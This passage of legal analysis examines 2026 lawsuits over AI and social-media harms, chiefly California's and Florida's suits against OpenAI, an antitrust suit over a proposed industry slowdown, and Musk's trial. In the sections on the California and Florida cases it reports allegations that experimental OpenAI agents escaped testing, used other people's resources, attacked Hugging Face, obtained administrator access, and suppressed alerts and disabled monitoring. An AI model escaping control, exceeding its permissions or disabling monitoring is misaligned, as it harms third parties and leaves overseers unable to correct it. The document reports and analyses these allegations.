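Juries in two states decided cases about social media and young users in March 2026. In Los Angeles, a woman known in court as K.G.M. said she had become addicted to Instagram and YouTube as a child and that this had damaged her mental health. She also sued TikTok and Snap, which settled before the trial.

Her lawyers showed the jury internal Meta documents. In one, from 2018, staff wrote that to win over teenagers the company had to "bring them in as tweens". In others, employees compared Instagram to a drug. Zuckerberg testified in person. He had told the Senate in 2024 that existing research had not shown that social media causes worse mental health in young people.

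The jury found that Meta and YouTube were negligent and failed to warn users. It awarded K.G.M. $3 million in compensation, with Meta to pay 70 per cent, and another $3 million in punitive damages. California juries can award punitive damages against a company that consciously disregarded other people's safety, and internal documents are often the best evidence of that. Both companies said they would appeal.

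A day earlier, a jury in Santa Fe had found that Meta broke New Mexico's consumer protection law by misleading people about how safe its platforms were for children. The state compared the company's public assurances with its internal research on child exploitation. The judge kept the state's public nuisance claim for a separate phase without a jury.

K.G.M.'s case is more useful to the nonprofits than *Philip Morris* because a company that knows of a danger and fails to take reasonable care can be negligent even if it never lied. But the jury in her case had to decide whether the two companies had helped to cause injuries that she could describe herself. The nonprofits have no such witness, because the catastrophe at issue has not happened.

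### When the company has already said it

If R. J. Reynolds had announced in 1954 that heavy smoking probably caused lung cancer, the government could hardly have accused it of hiding the link. AI companies can similarly point to their executives' public warnings to answer any claim that they concealed the risk of extinction.

Candour is a much weaker defence against a claim of nuisance or negligence, because a warning helps prove that the company knew of the danger, as in the lead-paint case. It might still help the company indirectly. Kessler and the two juries saw evidence that companies had played down a danger to keep customers, and concealment suggests that the people responsible knew they were doing wrong. An executive who describes a risk openly and asks Congress for rules makes a better impression, especially if the company has also spent heavily on safety.

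General warnings do not necessarily excuse misleading reassurances about a specific product. A carmaker that says traffic will ruin the planet has not told its customers that their brakes are faulty. The attorneys general of California and Florida accept that OpenAI has talked about the dangers of AI, but accuse it of misleading people about its own products and testing.

### California's case against OpenAI

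California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI four days after the nonprofits filed, in the same court and also under the UCL. He cites nearly a decade of OpenAI's warnings about cyberattacks as evidence that the company could foresee the July attack on Hugging Face, and calls its reassurances about safe testing misleading.

OpenAI warned of cyberattacks and also promised safe testing, and these statements hurt it more together than either would alone. It could have said that this attack took it by surprise if it had never mentioned the risk, and it would be hard to accuse of deception if it had given the warnings without the promise.

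According to Bonta, OpenAI deliberately leaves out or removes some safeguards while it trains and tests experimental models. This can be reasonable, because a developer cannot measure how well a model hacks if the model refuses to try. But it makes securing the test environment more important. Bonta alleges that in the weeks before the attack, OpenAI ignored or missed signs that its agents had already escaped and were using other people's resources.

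Bonta's case against OpenAI is the AI case most like *Philip Morris*, but his legal test is easier to meet. Judge Kessler had to find that the tobacco companies intended to deceive. Under California's Unfair Competition Law, a statement can be unlawful if it is likely to mislead the public, even if the company believed it. Bonta would still need to show what OpenAI promised and how its testing fell short.

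The most valuable statement in his complaint is OpenAI's admission to his office that it lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Unlike Amodei's forecast, this is a count of past events by the company that holds the logs. Neither Boone's nor Smalley's report, discussed below, quotes OpenAI disputing it.

The count is hard to interpret because Bonta's introduction does not explain what qualified as a loss of control or how serious most of the incidents were. An agent that briefly exceeds its permissions inside a test is much less alarming than the Hugging Face attack. Bonta describes at least one other serious incident, alleging that swarms of experimental agents obtained administrator-level access to critical systems inside OpenAI.

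Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, reports that Bonta cites two other admissions, which are closer to what the nonprofits need. In early October, OpenAI disclosed that agents it was using internally had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring. A month later, it published research finding that models become harder to supervise as they become more capable. The nonprofits' whole case for a cap on capability depends on that relationship, and none of their ten quotations describes it so directly.

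OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, replied that the lawsuit appears to single out OpenAI over a challenge that every major AI laboratory has identified. In the same statement, reported in *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026), OpenAI said that since the attack it had published a detailed technical report, commissioned and published an independent one, notified the affected organizations, strengthened its safeguards and created a framework for identifying and disclosing further misalignment.

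Pusateri's reply may help OpenAI against Bonta, who blames the attack on a company culture that puts growth before safety. It could hurt OpenAI in the nonprofits' case, because a problem shared by every major laboratory would support the nonprofits' argument that the technology is at fault rather than one company's carelessness. However, they could offer the statement only against OpenAI.

Bonta dismisses "science fiction fantasies" of rogue AI and presents the attack as an ordinary failure to control a known hazard. But a few paragraphs later, he quotes a warning that rapid progress could soon lead to an irreversible loss of control, and attributes it to "current and former employees of OpenAI". Florida attributes the same sentence to Paul Christiano, an OpenAI director. The difference may matter because a single director does not automatically speak for a company.

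Bonta wants the court to make OpenAI change its practices and give up the profits from them. He also wants civil penalties of $2,500 per violation from each defendant. If each of 80 losses of control counted as one violation, the total would be $200,000 per defendant. The state could ask for far more by counting misleading statements instead. Johnson & Johnson had to pay California about $302 million in penalties for deceptive marketing of pelvic mesh implants because the courts counted the marketing materials it had distributed.

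### Florida's case against OpenAI and Altman

Florida sued in June 2026, before the Hugging Face attack. Its case is mainly about people whom ChatGPT allegedly harmed, including a teenager who killed himself and the victims of a shooting at Florida State University. But the state also cites Altman's predictions about the end of the world and names him as a defendant.

The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) quotes Altman's 2015 line that AI will probably lead to the end of the world, and adds that "such a cavalier attitude is no joke". It also uses the passage about his survival supplies, including the guns and gold. Like the nonprofits, Florida gives only one of his three reasons for keeping them. The state concludes that Altman can plan for his own safety but "cannot be bothered" to consider the safety of Floridians.

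The lawsuit has better material from Altman's 2015 blog post. He wrote that a superhuman machine need not be evil to kill everyone, and that it would more likely wipe people out while pursuing some other goal because it did not care about them. This is a serious explanation of how a disaster might happen, and it resembles how OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face while pursuing a task. The nonprofits quote a more dramatic sentence from the same post.

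Florida relies on these remarks in the seventh of its ten claims, which alleges that ChatGPT has a defective design. One way to prove a defect is to show that a product's risks outweigh its benefits. The state alleges that OpenAI and Altman released ChatGPT knowing it could cause harm including, "according to them", human extinction.

That argument is weak. Altman made the remarks seven years before ChatGPT existed, and he was talking about superhuman machines, not chatbots. Even if a judge fully believed him, his remarks would not show that the ChatGPT of 2025 could end humanity. The state seems to recognize the problem, because its next paragraph turns to dangers it describes as more immediate, such as advice about self-harm and violence.

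OpenAI wrote in its 2023 technical report on GPT-4 that the model might respond to unsafe requests with undesirable content such as "advice on committing crimes". This warning is much less frightening than those about catastrophic risk, but much more relevant. The state uses it to argue that OpenAI had known for years about the kind of harm that later occurred in Florida.

Florida also contrasts OpenAI's promises with its conduct. OpenAI said that powerful AI turning against people could lead to human extinction, announced a team to prevent it, and pledged a fifth of its computing power to the work. Florida alleges that the team received 1 or 2 per cent, much of it on old hardware. OpenAI could reply that it had promised a fifth of the computing power it had secured when it made the pledge, spread over four years. Florida also alleges that Altman personally overruled safety staff who wanted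 more time to test GPT-4o, and that OpenAI tested the model for one week instead of months. If Florida proves this, it will have connected a warning to a particular decision, which the nonprofits do not do with their ten quotations.

Much of this comes from a *New Yorker* article based on interviews with more than a hundred people, so Florida will need witnesses or documents to prove it at trial.

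When Florida sued OpenAI, Attorney General James Uthmeier accused the company of concealing serious risks and suppressing internal safety warnings. The state also points to Altman's public warnings about human extinction. These claims are consistent only if they concern different dangers. Florida can say that Altman talked about extinction but failed to tell parents that ChatGPT might discuss suicide methods with their children.

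Florida alleges that Altman himself chose which ChatGPT features to release and directed the company's safety policies, so its claims against him do not depend on his speeches. The state has to show that he took part in the alleged wrongs, because a chief executive is not personally liable for everything a company does. His warnings could then help prove that he acted recklessly.

OpenAI lost a procedural dispute when a federal judge returned Florida's suit against the company and Altman to state court, Dickerson (2026) reported in September in *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court*. The state had sued only under Florida law and had expressly disclaimed any federal claim.

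### Florida's motion for an injunction

On 28 September, Uthmeier asked a circuit court in Highlands County for a temporary injunction, Florida's equivalent of a preliminary injunction. He wants OpenAI to stop developing new models without safety guardrails approved by an independent third party. The order would also bind Altman, according to Law360's *Fla. AG Seeks To Put Guardrails On OpenAI's Models*. It would also keep minors in Florida off ChatGPT.

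In June the state cited OpenAI's words as evidence of what the company knew, but in this motion Uthmeier treats them as something close to consent. *Stop calling it safe* (Stan, 2026) quotes his argument that the defendants have "publicly endorsed" such an order and have asked the government to "tie them to the mast". In a video, Uthmeier said Altman could join the state's request if he meant what he said about slowing down.

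The motion cites more recent statements than the complaint does. According to an Ars Technica report reposted in Slashdot's *Florida Invokes Extinction Fears In Legal Bid To Halt OpenAI Development* (2026), Uthmeier cites Christiano, an OpenAI essay called "An Alien Mind", and an open letter from 1,300 AI industry employees. The essay and the letter both call for enforced slowdowns if necessary. The essay is the most useful of the three against OpenAI because the company published it as its own.

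A company can support slowing the whole industry without agreeing to an order that restricts it alone. *Florida asks for order to halt ChatGPT development* (Walker and Lotz, 2026) reports a similar point from Pusateri, who said that OpenAI would work with the states on policies for the whole industry, "not just one company". *Florida AG files to block ChatGPT development and place restrictions on OpenAI* (Perry, 2026) reports Uthmeier's further claim that OpenAI has admitted it cannot regulate its own technology. That also goes too far, since a company can want outside rules because it distrusts its competitors or would fall behind if it slowed down alone.

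OpenAI would struggle to argue that independent oversight of frontier development is absurd or technically impossible, because it has published an essay in favour of enforced limits. The nonprofits could cite the essay against such a defence.

Uthmeier calls OpenAI "the greatest public nuisance ever created by the hand of man", capable of destroying global civilization. He cites more modest evidence: the Hugging Face attack, an attack on the coding service RubyGems, attempts to hack American government websites and unauthorized access to an Australian health site. He also cites an Axios report that OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were investigating tens of thousands of incidents. Walker and Lotz note that most of those investigated so far are not known to have caused harm outside the companies.

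No ruling on the motion had been reported by early December. A ruling may be the first indication of how much a judge will rely on an AI company's own warnings when deciding whether to restrict its research, though it would not bind a California court.

### The lawsuit against slowing down

On 12 September 2026, Amodei published an essay urging AI companies to cooperate on slowing development so that safety work could catch up. Altman, Musk and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis all responded favourably the same day. Six days later, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued the four companies that make them in federal court in the Northern District of California.

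ABC News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) reports that the subscribers believe the essay and the replies amounted to an agreement between competitors. They argue that slower progress would make their subscriptions worth less. They want to represent paying customers across the country in the suit, which does not name Meta as a defendant.

American antitrust law forbids competitors from agreeing to restrain trade unreasonably, but it allows a company to slow down on its own or to say publicly that everyone should. The subscribers therefore have to show that the four leaders made commitments to one another rather than merely sharing an opinion.

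The US Supreme Court considered a similar use of an executive's words in *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007). Customers alleged that regional telephone companies had agreed not to compete in each other's territories. They quoted the head of one company, Richard Notebaert, who had said that competing that way might bring in quick money "but that doesn't make it right". The court held that neither this remark nor the companies' similar behaviour was enough to suggest an agreement. It also noted that a judge could read the full newspaper articles that the customers had quoted in shortened form. The nonprofits shortened several of their quotations too, so the AI companies will probably ask the judge to read the full sources, although California has its own rules on what a judge may consider this early in a case.

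The subscribers have more evidence than the telephone customers did, because Amodei made a proposal and his rivals answered it within hours. He also wrote that the government should issue "a narrow waiver" for certain safety conversations, so the subscribers can argue he knew such talks carried a legal risk. Altman replied that OpenAI did not need to wait for an antitrust exemption before starting work. But he was talking about work to give the public confidence in AI safety, which is different from promising a competitor to train models more slowly.

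If the subscribers prove an agreement, the companies might not be able to defend it by pointing to the danger of AI. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers had banned competitive bidding among themselves, arguing that low bids would lead to shoddy work and endanger the public. The Supreme Court refused to consider whether this was true, because Congress had already chosen competition. By that reasoning, a judge could accept everything Amodei says about catastrophe and still find an agreement illegal. The AI companies would answer that shared safety standards are different from a ban on competition, and courts allow many industries to set such standards together.

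### The same words in both directions

Amodei's essay can count against Anthropic in two lawsuits that seek opposite outcomes. The nonprofits can use it to show that he thinks AI is moving dangerously fast and that a slowdown is possible, but they also have to persuade a judge that the danger he describes is real. The subscribers can use it as the opening offer in an illegal agreement with his rivals, and they only have to show that the rivals accepted it.

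The subscribers do not deny the danger either. Their lead lawyer, Nick Rowley, told reporters that AI "could kill us all" if powerful companies control its safety through private agreements. The nonprofits use almost the same words in their complaint. Both groups doubt that the companies can police themselves, but the subscribers object to private deals between rivals, while the nonprofits object to the companies continuing to build AI.

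A company could avoid some of the conflict by acting alone, as Anthropic did when it delayed training its next model, or by asking the government for rules that bind everyone. Staying silent would not protect a company from every lawsuit. Zuckerberg stayed out of the September exchange and avoided the antitrust suit, but the nonprofits sued Meta anyway.

The companies could cite the antitrust suit in their defence against the nonprofits, arguing that the law prevents them from slowing down together. This might backfire, because it supports one of the better arguments for the freeze. If competitors cannot safely agree to stop and none of them wants to stop alone, a court order binding all five groups would solve the problem without any agreement between them.

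A settlement would be riskier because if the five groups ended the nonprofits' lawsuit by jointly promising to limit their models, subscribers could challenge that promise as another agreement between competitors. The Supreme Court held in *FTC v. Actavis* (2013) that an agreement can still violate antitrust law even if it settles a lawsuit.

### Extinction in Musk's trial against OpenAI

Only one of these disputes between or against AI companies has reached a jury. Musk sued OpenAI, Altman and others, claiming they had taken his donations for a charity and then turned the charity into a business. He relied on the founders' early promises to develop AI safely for the benefit of humanity.

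In March 2025 the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California (2025) refused to block OpenAI's restructuring before trial, but offered an early trial date. Musk had tried to bring in California Attorney General Bonta as a fellow plaintiff, but Bonta had not responded by the time of the ruling. Twenty months later, Bonta sued OpenAI over different conduct.

The trial began in Oakland in late April 2026. Musk told the jury that AI could kill everyone. His lawyers wanted to pursue the subject, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers stopped them, saying the trial was not about the safety risks of AI. She also limited what Musk's expert, the computer scientist Stuart Russell, could say about threats to human survival. The jury heard about fears of dangerous AI mainly as part of OpenAI's history, because those fears were among Musk's stated reasons for helping to found it.

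Her decision followed from the claims, which required the jury to consider what the founders promised and whether they kept their word. The probability of extinction would not have helped jurors answer either question, and it could have distracted them or frightened them into siding with Musk. The judge in the nonprofits' case could not set the subject aside on the same ground, because the nonprofits are suing over the danger itself. But OpenAI could still use the ruling to argue that talk of extinction should stay out of disputes it does not help resolve, such as whether a particular incident broke California's hacking law.

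The jury decided in May that Musk had waited too long to sue, and Gonzalez Rogers accepted its verdict. The case therefore did not resolve whether the founders' statements about safety created a legal duty.

The trial did produce evidence for other plaintiffs. Within weeks, Florida's complaint cited news reports about it. The state quoted the diary of OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, who asked himself in 2017 what would "take me to $1B". It also quoted a former director, Tasha McCauley, who described a "toxic culture of lying" under Altman. Both statements could help Florida argue that OpenAI put money ahead of the dangers its leaders described, although neither is about extinction.

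Gonzalez Rogers also told Musk's lawyers she found it ironic that he was building a company in the same field despite the risks he described. The remark had no effect on the verdict, but the nonprofits now make a similar allegation against SpaceX.
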